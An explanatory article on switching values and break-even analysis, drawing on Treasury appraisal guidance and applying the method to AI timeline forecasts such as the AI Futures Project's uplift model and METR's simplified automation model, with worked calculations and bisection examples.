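# Switching values and break-even analysis for AI forecasting conclusions

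## What a switching value is and where the method comes from

A switching value is the value that one number in a calculation must reach for the conclusion to change. Accountants, economists and government analysts calculate switching values when they have to act on figures they do not fully trust, such as a builder's quote or a forecast of demand. They work backward from the conclusion to find this value, then ask whether the number could realistically reach it. Forecasts about AI and decisions about how much to spend on AI safety also rest on many such figures.

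Suppose that at the start of 2027 the best AI systems can complete software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and that this length doubles every four months. (Both figures are made up.) Reaching tasks of 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work, would take six doublings, or 24 months, so the systems would get there at the start of 2029. Now suppose the question is only whether they will get there before 2030. The start of 2030 is 36 months after the start of 2027, which leaves six months for each of the six doublings. The answer changes from yes to no as the doubling time rises past six months, so six months is the switching value of the doubling time.

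The standard terms all fit this example. An input, or parameter, is a number that goes into the model: here the starting length, the doubling time and the target. The base case is the set of input values that the modeller thinks best, in this case 16 hours, four months and 1,024 hours, and changes count from there. The output is the arrival date. The cutoff is the level of the output at which the conclusion changes, here the start of 2030. If f(x) is the output when one input has the value x and every other input stays at its base-case value, and c is the cutoff, then the switching value x* is the solution of f(x*) = c. For the doubling time d, in months:

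d × log₂(1,024 / 16) = 36, so d = 36 / 6 = 6

The other two inputs also have switching values. At four months per doubling, nine doublings fit into 36 months, so the starting length could fall to 2 hours, or the target could rise to 8,192 hours (about four years of work), before the answer changed. When the cutoff is the point where costs equal benefits, the older name for the switching value is the break-even value.

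Few forecasters would commit to a single doubling time. Suppose one of them thinks three, four, five, six and seven months are equally likely. The arrival dates are then 18, 24, 30, 36 and 42 months out. The middle one, July 2029, is the median date, by which the forecast gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. To push the median to the start of 2030, every doubling time in the list would have to be a fifth longer. With several uncertain inputs, the number of combinations grows quickly. Pannell (1997), in *Sensitivity analysis of normative economic models*, calculated that eight inputs at five levels each need 390,625 runs of a model, or about nine months of computing at a minute a run. Modellers often use Monte Carlo simulation instead, running the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges and taking the median date from the results.

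### How much the output moves, and whether the conclusion flips

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs and watching the output. Much of it measures how far the output moves when an input moves by a given amount. Switching-value analysis measures how far an input must move before the conclusion changes. The two measures can give very different impressions of which inputs matter.

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) shows the difference with Option Willow, an imaginary scheme to improve a public service. The scheme costs £2,000,000 at the outset, then brings benefits and running costs for five years. After the Treasury removes inflation and discounts later years (counting a pound next year as worth a little less than a pound now), the benefits exceed the costs by £582,000. The analysts in the example think that equipment might cost 20% more than planned,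 or 40% more at worst. The 40% overrun reduces the net value by about a quarter, to £432,000, so the benefits still exceed the costs.

The Treasury then solves for the initial investment at which net value is zero and gets £2,582,000, or 29% above plan. The same calculation works for Willow's other inputs.

| Input | Base case | Value at which net value is zero | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
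| Total discounted benefits | £3,540,000 | £2,958,000 | 16% lower |
| Initial investment | £2,000,000 | £2,582,000 | 29% higher |
| Equipment costs, first year (later years in step) | £80,000 | about £204,000 | 155% higher |
| Discount rate | 3.5% | about 13% | nearly four times as high |

Equipment would have to cost two and a half times the planned amount to change the verdict on the Willow scheme, which is far beyond the analysts' worst case. The University of York (2026) reports that the government has cut its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. Willow's net value at the new rate is about £619,000, so the verdict would not change.

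If the investment had been £2,550,000, Willow's net value would still be positive, but only by £32,000. A 10% rise in equipment costs, which lowers net value by about £37,500, would then make it negative. Equipment costs affect net value exactly as much as before, but the base case is now closer to the cutoff. Whether an input can overturn a conclusion therefore depends on the distance to the cutoff as well as on how strongly the input affects net value.

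Some inputs have no switching value. If the AI example also included a chance p that a chip shortage delays everything by six months, the expected wait would be 24 + 6p months. Since p cannot exceed 1, the expected wait would never pass 30 months, and a reader would still expect arrival before 2030 whatever probability they gave the shortage.

A switching value can be estimated from a sensitivity result by dividing the distance to the cutoff by the effect of one unit of the input. This is exact when each unit has the same effect. For example, each extra pound of Willow's costs takes off a pound of value, and each extra month of doubling time adds six months to the wait. The method fails badly for the starting length, because each hour less delays arrival by more as the starting length shrinks. Near 16 hours, the delay is about 0.36 months per hour, so a straight line puts the 12-month delay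 at a starting length of minus 17 hours, when the true answer is 2 hours.

Pannell reports both elasticities and break-even values for MIDAS, a model of farms in Western Australia that picks the most profitable mix of crops and grazing. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output for each 1% change in an input. The highest on his list is 1.5, for the effect of the wheat price on the best area of wheat. Yet on one type of soil, where the model's best use of the land is pasture, the wheat price would have to rise by 50% before crops became as profitable. The price of lupins, a grain legume, would have to rise by 130%. Because the elasticity describes the farm as a whole, a farmer deciding what to do with that soil needs the break-even value.

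### Where the method comes from

The oldest form is the break-even point in accounting. A workshop that pays £60,000 a year in rent and wages, and makes £20 on each chair after materials, covers its costs at 3,000 chairs a year. The owner only needs to judge whether sales will be above or below 3,000, not predict them exactly.

Governments took up the same idea for public spending. British government departments planning significant spending must follow the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of proposals. The current edition, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), defines a switching value as the figure that an important variable "would need to change to such that an option stops representing value for money". Analysts must calculate switching values for at least the option they recommend.

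The definition of a switching value has changed over the years. The 2003 edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book* describes how much a benefit would have to fall, or a cost rise, before an option was no longer worth undertaking. By the time of HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2022)*, the term meant the value an input would have to take for the recommendation to change or funding to be refused. The present edition still defines it as the value an input would have to take, but ties it to value for money. This is a loose cutoff, because the Treasury now treats value for money as a balanced judgement that includes effects that can't be given a monetary value, and tells analysts not to reject a scheme just because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below some figure. In the Willow example, the Treasury uses a net value of zero as the cutoff. An analyst who wants a numerical switching value has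 to pick a cutoff that can be calculated, and the result depends on how well that cutoff is chosen.

Examples in older editions also show why the method is useful. In the 2003 text, a £1 million computer system that replaces 15 staff comes out £247,000 ahead over ten years, but it loses £168,000 if it replaces only 10. This sensitivity test doesn't show a reader who expects 12 or 13 whether the system would break even. The break-even number is just over 12, since the system loses about £2,000 at 12 and comes out ahead at 13. In the 2022 edition, a scheme to clean up a contaminated 39-acre site fails because it would cost £10 million and bring £8 million in benefits, assuming the cleaned land is worth £200,000 an acre. It would break even at about £251,000 an acre, which officials can compare with local land prices.

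Analysts also use break-even values for things they cannot price. If one option costs £2 million more than another and its extra benefits have no market price, choosing it means judging those benefits to be worth at least £2 million. The Treasury recommended this reasoning in 2003 and still does.

The United States has a similar rule for regulations. In Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House body that reviews regulations, asks agencies how small a regulation's unquantified benefits could be before its net benefits fell to zero. If a regulation costs $50 million a year and brings $40 million a year in benefits that the agency can count, the other benefits must be worth at least $10 million a year for it to break even. OMB replaced the 2003 circular with a longer one in 2023. The article *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records that OMB rescinded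 the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the old one.

Health economists call the method threshold analysis. Many health systems will pay for a treatment only if each extra year of healthy life costs less than a set amount. If the limit is £30,000 and a drug adds half a healthy year, the drug is worth buying at up to £15,000. At £12,000, the gain could shrink to 0.4 of a year before the drug stopped being worth buying. A health service can use this even when the trials are too short to show how long the benefit lasts.

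Pannell's 1997 review brought these habits together for economists, who, he said, used sensitivity analysis constantly but wrote almost nothing about how to do it. He argued that simple methods, changing one input at a time and reporting break-even values, are respectable as long as the modeller treats each result as evidence that should raise or lower confidence in the recommended course. If the break-even value lies outside any reasonable range, a decision maker can stop worrying about that input. Otherwise, there is a case for spending money to find out its true value.

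He also saw that a flip may not matter much. Two options can change places at some price but differ so little on either side of it that a wrong choice loses little. Or the loss from choosing wrongly may be small in one direction and large in the other, and then the advice should be "if in doubt, do X". A switching value shows where the better option changes but not how much is lost by missing the change, so an analyst has to work that out separately.

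### Why it suits forecasts about AI

Willow's analysts could ask suppliers about equipment prices, but AI forecasters have no comparable source for the pace of AI progress in 2029 or the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe. Many inputs to AI forecasts are guesses, some informed by data and some hardly at all, and well-informed people make very different guesses. If a forecast reports only its median date, a reader who rejects one of the guesses can only reject the forecast.

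The same reader can still use a switching value. Suppose three people expect the doubling time in the opening example to be three, five and eight months. The first two disagree about the input but agree that the 1,024-hour task falls before 2030, since both their estimates are under six months. The third disagrees with that conclusion, and all three now know that the question to settle is whether the doubling time is under six months. Pannell valued sensitivity analysis partly because it lets people test their different views of an input and find out whether the differences matter. They don't have to agree on probabilities first. But the reader has to judge which side of six months is more likely, and may have no better idea of the doubling time than the forecaster had.

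The comparison is also reliable only for a reader who accepts the model's other inputs. Changing only the starting length to 8 hours puts the arrival date 28 months out, and changing only the doubling time to five and a half months puts it 33 months out. Both are within the 36-month limit. Changing both inputs means seven doublings of five and a half months each, or 38.5 months, so the conclusion changes even though neither input has reached its own switching value.

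## Stating a conclusion precisely and solving for one switching value

An analyst can't calculate a switching value for the claim that AI will automate coding soon without first choosing an output (such as the date of some milestone), a statistic that picks one figure out of a spread of forecasts, and a cutoff. Each has several sensible options, and the choices sometimes settle whether the claim is true before anyone changes an input.

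### Choosing the output, the statistic and the cutoff

"Automating coding" could mean that AI writes most new code, that firms stop hiring programmers, or that programmers work several times faster. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a stricter milestone called Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. A company could have that preference and still employ all its engineers, so someone planning a retraining scheme for programmers needs a different output, such as the number of programming jobs.

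Confusion over milestones is common. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that people may have in mind when they talk about AI timelines, including the development of a system with particular abilities, its effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Two forecasters who agree about everything can still give dates years apart if they are dating different events.

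The statistic matters as much. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each published a forecast for Automated Coder in August 2026:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

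Kokotajlo and Halstead agree that Automated Coder will more likely than not arrive before the start of 2030, and Lifland puts the chance at about 50%. None of the three gives it a 90% chance of arriving by then. Kokotajlo reaches 90% a few months after that date, and Lifland reaches it four decades after. A security team that wants to be ready for anything with a 10% chance of happening would need to be ready by mid-2027 or earlier under all three forecasts.

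The table also shows why a conclusion needs to name the forecaster. AI Futures has no single forecast whose inputs an analyst could vary, and a small change that flips Lifland's conclusion would not change Kokotajlo's.

A probability by a fixed date is often a better output than a median, because it shows how close the forecast is to crossing 50%, where the conclusion changes. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030. He thought that was too confident and cut it to 60%, mostly to allow for things the model leaves out. Both figures put the median before 2030, so a yes-or-no answer would not show that the margin above 50% had halved, from 20 points to 10.

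Forecasts also come with conditions. The project's August forecasts assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down, for example. Its authors admitted that they had been unclear about this before, and that some of them had been assuming the opposite of what their supplementary materials implied. For a reader who wants to know what will actually happen, the condition can matter more than any input in the model. Let q be the chance of a slowdown big enough to push Automated Coder past the start of 2030. Someone who otherwise accepts Halstead's 60% then has

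chance before 2030 = 0.6 × (1 − q)

This falls to one half when q is 1/6. A reader who thinks such a slowdown is more than 17% likely should bet on a date after 2030, even if they agree with everything in Halstead's forecast. Kokotajlo puts the chance at a little under 90%, so for him q would have to exceed 40%.

The last thing to specify is the cutoff, and a good one comes from a decision. If an AI company is building a more secure data centre, wants it ready before an Automated Coder exists, and expects construction to finish in January 2029, then January 2029 is the cutoff, because the data centre will be ready in time only if the milestone comes later. The start of 2030 is a round number that is useful for comparing forecasts, but nothing gets better or worse when a median crosses it. Round-number cutoffs are also easy to misread. "By 2030" can mean before the year starts or before it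 ends, and that 12-month difference can change a switching value by a third.

With all the choices made, the loose claim becomes: *on Kokotajlo's median inputs of August 2026, and if AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, the leading AI company will have an Automated Coder before 1 January 2030.*

### Solving the uplift model

The project's full model is a large computer simulation, but its August post also describes a version with three inputs that a reader can work through by hand. The simpler version is based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so the model tracks the extra speed, which is uplift minus one. It assumes that this extra speed doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder.

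The three inputs are the uplift now (U₀), the uplift at which a company would have an Automated Coder (U₁), and the doubling time of the extra speed (D), which is the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's medians are 2x, 20x and 5 months. The extra speed therefore starts at 1 and doubles to 2 after 5 months, which makes the uplift 3x. The uplift is 5x after 10 months, 9x after 15 months and 17x after 20 months, and it reaches 20x after about 21 months.

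For any other inputs, write the uplift after t months as

U(t) − 1 = (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/D)

Set U(t) equal to U₁ and divide both sides by U₀ − 1. The power of two on the right is then the number of times over that the extra speed has to grow, and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

t = D × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

With Kokotajlo's medians, this is 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 5 × 4.25, or about 21 months. Counting from the post's publication date, 16 August 2026, gives late May 2028. The project's web app for this simple model also gives May 2028.

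The project also used the formula in reverse to estimate D. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold increase or about 3.6 doublings, so each doubling took about two months. The project raised this estimate to about 3.5 months because the latest model in the survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo raised it further to 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought the pace was slower.

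To find the switching values, set t to the time left before the cutoff. Counting from 1 September 2026, 1 January 2030 is 40 months away. The doubling time is the easiest:

D = 40 / log₂(19) = 40 / 4.25 ≈ 9.4 months

To find the switching values of the other two inputs, we hold D at 5 months. Forty months then contain eight doublings, which multiply the extra speed by 256. If the uplift needed is 20x, the extra speed today could be as low as 19/256, or 0.074, which makes the switching value of U₀ about 1.07x. If the uplift today is 2x, the extra speed could reach 256 by the cutoff, so the switching value of U₁ is 257x.

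So the conclusion holds unless the doubling time is nearly twice Kokotajlo's figure, AI currently speeds engineers up by less than 7%, or an Automated Coder would have to make them more than 257 times as fast. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound for today's speedup, which is just below the switching value and would put Automated Coder in May 2030.

### Why the required uplift hardly matters

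Raising the uplift needed for an Automated Coder from 20x to 32x delays the date by only three and a half months, even though this seems the least certain of the three inputs, since nobody has ever seen an Automated Coder. The 32x figure is the median case in the full AI Futures Model. The simple model uses 20x because AIs can do coding tasks in less efficient ways than a human would, which the full model doesn't account for.

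The reason is that the wait grows with the logarithm of U₁ − 1. Each doubling of U₁ − 1 adds one five-month doubling to the wait, however large U₁ already is. Going from 20x to 39x adds five months, and so does going from 39x to 77x. The base case has nearly 19 months to spare before 2030, enough for 3.75 extra doublings, which would multiply U₁ − 1 by about 13.5. A straight-line estimate from the slope near 20x would put the switching value at only 69x.

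The present uplift goes through the same logarithm, and its extra speed can also change by a factor of 13.5 before the conclusion flips, but the change is downward from a small number. Dividing an extra speed of 1 by 13.5 leaves 0.074, or an uplift of about 1.07x, which a survey could easily fail to distinguish from 1.15x. Below about 1.5x, differences in uplift that sound trivial shift the forecast a lot. An uplift of 1.05x instead of 1.10x delays Automated Coder by five months, the same delay as 2x instead of 3x.

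All this depends on the spare time, which shrinks as the cutoff comes closer:

| Conclusion | Months left from 1 September 2026 | Doubling time (base case 5 months) | Uplift now (base case 2x) | Uplift needed (base case 20x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2028 | 16 | 3.8 months | 3.1x | 10x |
| Before July 2028 | 22 | 5.2 months | 1.9x | 22x |
| Before January 2029 | 28 | 6.6 months | 1.4x | 50x |
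| Before January 2030 | 40 | 9.4 months | 1.07x | 257x |

For July 2028, the base case meets the cutoff with less than a month to spare, and replacing 20x with the full model's 32x reverses the conclusion. The logarithm still dampens the effect of U₁, but the margin is so small that this makes little difference. The company with the data centre due in January 2029 is an intermediate case. Its builders would finish too late on Kokotajlo's inputs, but in time if the doubling time were above 6.6 months.

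In the January 2028 row, the conclusion flips the other way, from false to true. On the base-case inputs, Automated Coder arrives in 2028, so the claim that it will arrive before January 2028 is false. The switching values that would make the claim true are a doubling time a quarter shorter, an uplift today of 3.1x, or a requirement of only 10x. A switching value should always be reported with the direction of the flip, because the number alone does not show whether the claim was true or false on the base-case inputs.

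The base-case formula combines three medians into a single date, which is generally not the median date. In a made-up example, D is equally likely to be 3, 5 or 10 months, and the number of doublings needed is equally likely to be 3, 4 or 9. The medians, 5 and 4, give 20 months. But the nine possible waits are 9, 12, 15, 20, 27, 30, 40, 45 and 90 months, so the median wait is 27 months. The median wait is longer because both inputs have long upper tails. Conclusions about a median date, and their switching values, therefore require the full distributions of the inputs.

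The switching value for the doubling time is still easy to find, because the median wait is proportional to the doubling time. With a median of 27 months and a cutoff at 40, the conclusion changes once every doubling time is about 48% longer. For the other inputs, the analyst has to recalculate the spread at each trial value.

### Solving again after an update

Forecasters change their inputs, so a switching value also needs a date. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, April 2026), Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. At the time, the model relied on time horizons, the length of software task that AI systems can complete. The update cut the time it takes that length to double from 5.5 months to 4, and the length needed for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one. By August, uplift and company revenue had been added as ways to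 estimate the date, and his median was November 2027.

In November, the project's next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), switched its main forecast to a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers but no AI. All the authors now expect it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the 50% mark for it only just before 2029.

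A report on the pace of research inside Anthropic influenced them most. It came from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. From it they estimated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

The present uplift is the first input to revisit when updating the simple model, because recent estimates of it differ widely. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about 12x. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that this figure comes from informal Slack polls, and calculates a speed-up of only about 1.3x from a survey of OpenAI's researchers. That survey compared frontier AI with an older model,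 GPT-5.2, so the speed-up over having no AI would be larger. Both figures cover research work in general, not just coding.

Both figures can go into the formula anyway, with D still at 5 months, U₁ at 20x, and time counted from 1 November 2026. An uplift of 12x gives Automated Coder in about four months, and an uplift of 1.3x gives it in about 30 months, or late April 2029. The start of 2030 is now 38 months off, and the switching value of the present uplift is 1.10x. Both figures are above that, so the two sides can disagree without changing the conclusion about 2030. With the start of 2028 as the cutoff, the switching value is 3.7x, which lies between the two figures, so the conclusion depends on which one is closer to the truth.

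### When there is no formula to rearrange

Most forecasting models are too complicated to solve on paper. The full AI Futures Model has 33 inputs, and some of them affect the pace of progress, which both affects and depends on how fast AI improves. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) singles out one input in an earlier version of the AI Futures Model that can move Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This input, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before. Its switching value for a 2030 cutoff must lie between the settings that give those two dates, and an analyst can find it by bisection, running the model repeatedly and halving the range between settings each time.

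The made-up systems from the opening example, with six doublings to go and 36 months to make them, show how it works. Let the first doubling still take four months, but let each later one take g times as long as the one before. The wait is then

4 × (1 + g + g² + g³ + g⁴ + g⁵)

and no simple rearrangement gives the g that makes this 36.

Bisection starts by finding two values of the input that give opposite answers. At g = 1 the systems arrive in time, and at g = 1.4 they take 65 months and arrive late, so the switching value lies between them. Then the analyst tries the midpoint and keeps whichever half still has opposite answers at its two ends:

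| Value of g tried | Months to target | In time? | Switching value lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 39.7 | No | 1 and 1.2 |
| 1.1 | 30.9 | Yes | 1.1 and 1.2 |
| 1.15 | 35.0 | Yes | 1.15 and 1.2 |
| 1.175 | 37.3 | No | 1.15 and 1.175 |
| 1.1625 | 36.1 | No | 1.15 and 1.1625 |

Five runs narrow the gap from 0.4 to 0.0125, and a few more give a switching value of 1.161. The conclusion holds if each doubling takes less than about 16% longer than the one before.

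Each run halves the remaining gap, so ten runs shrink it about a thousandfold. Finding a switching value for each of 33 inputs would take around 330 runs, plus a few to set the starting points. That is far fewer than Pannell's count for a full grid of eight inputs, but it doesn't find combinations of input changes that together switch the conclusion.

Bisection uses only whether each run reaches the milestone before or after the cutoff. A run that never reaches the milestone counts as after. The output may also jump past the cutoff without ever equalling it, for example because the milestone has to wait for a new data centre to open. Bisection still converges on the input value where the jump occurs.

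When the output is a median from a Monte Carlo simulation, each "run" means the whole simulation, and its result is noisy. The simplest test is whether the milestone comes before the cutoff in more than half of the simulated futures. If the true share is 50%, the estimate will typically be about 1.6 percentage points too high or too low with 1,000 futures, and about half a point off with 10,000. An analyst who gets 50.4% from 1,000 futures therefore can't tell which half of the gap to keep. Using the same random draws for every trial value removes most of this problem, because the results then differ only through the input under test.

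Before bisecting, the analyst should run the model at perhaps five or ten values spread across the input's whole plausible range to check that the output moves in one direction. If it does and every value gives the same conclusion, the input has no switching value in that range. The analyst should then report something like "no change for any doubling time between 2 and 9 months", stating the range because a wider one might contain a switching value.

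An output that changes direction as the input increases can have two switching values, and testing only the extremes can miss both. Suppose a company splits its computing power between experiments, which produce new ideas, and large training runs, which put them to use. The wait for some milestone is 6 / (s × (1 − s)) months, where s is the share for experiments. An even split gives 24 months, while shares of 10% and 90% both give about 67 months. An analyst who tested only those two extremes against a 36-month cutoff would get "too late" twice and conclude that the split made no difference. But the milestone arrives in time at any share between the two switching values, which are about 21% and 79%. Testing a spread of values reveals this pattern, and a separate bisection on each side of the even split finds the two crossings. The analyst should report the range from 21% to 79%, because either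 number alone would suggest that a larger share for experiments always helps or always hurts.

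## Finding combinations of inputs that flip a forecast, and plotting them

A forecast's conclusion can hold when each input is varied alone and still flip when two inputs are both moderately wrong. An analyst can find such pairs by drawing a switching curve, the set of input combinations that put the output on the cutoff.

### A switching curve for two inputs

With Kokotajlo's required uplift of 20x and 40 months left until the start of 2030, the uplift formula gives a switching value of the doubling time D for every level of today's uplift U₀:

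D = 40 / log₂(19 / (U₀ − 1))

| Uplift now | Doublings still needed | Switching value of the doubling time | Same, if an Automated Coder needs 32x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05x | 8.6 | 4.7 months | 4.3 months |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 6.1 months | 5.5 months |
| 1.4x | 5.6 | 7.2 months | 6.4 months |
| 2x | 4.2 | 9.4 months | 8.1 months |
| 4x | 2.7 | 15.0 months | 11.9 months |

Each row gives one point on the curve. A doubling time longer than the row's value delays Automated Coder until after the start of 2030.

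If today's uplift is 1.4x instead of Kokotajlo's 2x, his date moves from May 2028 to the end of that year. If the doubling time is 7.2 months instead of 5, the date moves to March 2029. Neither change alone flips the conclusion, because each is well short of its switching value (1.07x and 9.4 months). Both changes together do flip it, because the wait becomes 5.57 doublings of 7.2 months, or just over 40 months, and Automated Coder arrives a few days into 2030.

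The plot has today's uplift on the horizontal axis and the doubling time on the vertical axis. A curve joins the points, and shading above it marks where the milestone comes too late. The plot also shows the base case and any rival estimates. A logarithmic scale for the extra speed (uplift minus one) keeps the low values, which matter most, from bunching up at the left edge.

Most of the estimates Lifland and colleagues considered in August fall in the unshaded area. Coding uplift was 4x in Anthropic's staff survey, and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. At 1.7x, the doubling time would have to exceed 8.4 months to fall in the shaded area, but estimates range from about two to five months.

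The same curve applies to other cutoffs after rescaling, because the switching value of the doubling time is proportional to the months left. The data centre due in January 2029 is 28 months away, so every doubling time in the table shrinks by 30%. At an uplift of 1.4x, the switching value is then 5.0 months, almost exactly Kokotajlo's figure.

A third input moves the whole curve, as the last column shows. The three inputs define a surface, which is hard to read on paper, so analysts usually draw two or three curves on one map and label each with its value of the third input. The curves also assume a constant doubling time, as the formula does. In the AI Futures Project's full model, the doubling time shortens as AIs get close to the milestone, so today's doubling time could be slightly longer than the curve allows and still meet the cutoff.

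### METR's simplified timelines model

Most forecasting models can't be solved for a curve like this, so the analyst has to build the plot from simulations. A convenient example is the 8-input model that Thomas Kwa of METR published in February 2026 as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model. It forecasts the date when AI will have automated 99% of the work of AI research and development.

It has two equations. The first gives the rate at which software efficiency S improves:

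S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when f reaches 50% there are twice as many people on each remaining task, and at 99% there are a hundred times as many. The exponents α and ζ set how much research output rises with labour and with compute. The difficulty exponent β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Each doubling of S divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β (1.23 when β is 0.3, and 2 when β is 1), unless research effort grows to compensate.

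The second equation turns capability into automation:

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

C × S is effective compute, which counts better software as if it were more hardware. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 without reaching either. An equivalent form is easier to use by hand. If the odds of automation are f / (1 − f), then

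odds = (C × S / E)^v

Kwa calls v the automation velocity and reports its inverse, 1/v, the slowness of automation. Going from 50% to 73% automated takes an e^(1/v)-fold increase in effective compute, or about 4.5-fold at a slowness of 1.5 and 37-fold at 3.6.

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
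| Fraction of tasks automated in January 2026, f | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of the returns, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour, L | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute, C | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slowing from 2x in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058 |

Kwa describes these values as educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around. He draws the uncertain ones independently from triangular distributions, which peak at one value and fall linearly to zero at both ends of the range. Over many draws, the median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in the note's introduction but mid-2032 in its list of observations.

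A simple calculation shows roughly where the date comes from. With 37.5% of tasks automated in January 2026, the odds are 0.6, and at 99% they are 99, so the odds have to rise 165-fold. At a slowness of 2.85, the middle of the range, effective compute must grow 165^2.85, or about 2.1 million-fold. It initially grows 5 × 2.6 = 13-fold a year, and at that pace it would take 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The simulation's date is about a year later, largely because the growth of labour and compute slows after 2029.

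The starting fraction is the input most open to revision since February. Kwa (2026) estimated in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, after the company reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. A doubling corresponds to 50% automated, the top of his January range. By the same hand calculation, starting from 50% instead of 37.5% brings the date forward by only seven months.

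### Reading a threshold plot

For each of its sensitivity plots, METR fixes one input at a series of values, draws the others at random each time, and plots the median year of 99% automation against the fixed input. If a reader adds a horizontal line at the cutoff, the curve crosses it at the switching value. The curves for slowness and the difficulty exponent rise the most. The others are fairly flat. Even the curve for labour's share is fairly flat, because labour and compute are both growing fast and the relative weight given to each matters little.

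Kwa uses these plots to argue that any reasonable model will forecast superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. He reports that the median reaches 2036 only if slowness exceeds 3.6, and that a difficulty exponent of 0.9 still gives a median of 2034. He infers that both would have to be high to get a date after 2036.

The inference doesn't follow from those figures. A slowness above 3.6 is enough to move the median into 2036 while the difficulty exponent varies over its ordinary range. Nor is 3.6 an exotic value, since Kwa's own range runs to 4.2. METR doesn't report how much of the distribution lies beyond it, but the sum is short. If the triangle peaks in the middle of the range, the share above 3.6 is

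(4.2 − 3.6)² / (2.7 × 1.35) ≈ 10%

David Rein, a colleague of Kwa's, would start the range at 2.1, which raises the share to 16%. At every slowness in that tail, at least half of the simulated futures reach 99% automation in 2036 or later. So at least 5% of all the futures in Kwa's simulation reach it that late, even without counting those that combine a lower slowness with a high difficulty exponent.

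Kwa's wording gives him a partial defense, because "into 2036" and "after 2036" are a year apart. Going from 2.85 to 3.6 moves the median by a little over three years, so the extra year would raise the switching value to roughly 3.85. Only about 3% of the distribution lies beyond that, so a flip is unlikely, but changing this one input could still cause it.

The difficulty exponent probably can't flip the conclusion alone. At 0.9, it leaves the median about two years short of 2036, and only about 4% of its distribution lies above that value. But a high exponent can lower the slowness needed to reach 2036. To find out by how much, METR would have to fix both inputs at once and draw the switching curve. Ten values of the exponent, with a ten-step bisection on slowness for each, would take 100 simulations.

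### Pitfalls when the inputs are uncertain

Fixing an input gives a different answer from leaving it uncertain and shifting its range. In the earlier made-up forecast with a median wait of 27 months, the doubling time is 3, 5 or 10 months and the number of doublings is 3, 4 or 9. Fixing the doubling time at its median of 5 months gives waits of 15, 20 and 45 months, so the median wait falls by seven months to 20.

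The switching values differ too. With a 40-month cutoff, a fixed doubling time has to reach 10 months to flip the forecast. If the doubling time stays uncertain, the whole list of possible values has to stretch by 48%, which raises the middle value to only 7.4 months. The 10-month figure suits a reader who expects to learn the true doubling time, while the 48% figure suits one who suspects that the forecaster's whole range is too low.

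Reusing the same random draws at every point gives a smooth curve, but the curve may be in the wrong place, because an unlucky set of draws shifts every point in the same direction. One way to check for this is to repeat the whole search with several different sets of draws and report the spread of the crossings.

The width of that spread depends on how steeply the output changes near the cutoff. Suppose the share of METR's simulated futures arriving before 2036 falls by 10 percentage points for each 0.1 rise in slowness (an invented slope). With 1,000 runs, an error of two standard deviations is about 3 points, so the switching value is 3.6 give or take 0.03. With only 40 runs, the number of trajectories METR's graphs display, the error is about 16 points. The switching value could then be anywhere from 3.44 to 3.76, which would put between 5% and 16% of the triangular distribution beyond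 it.

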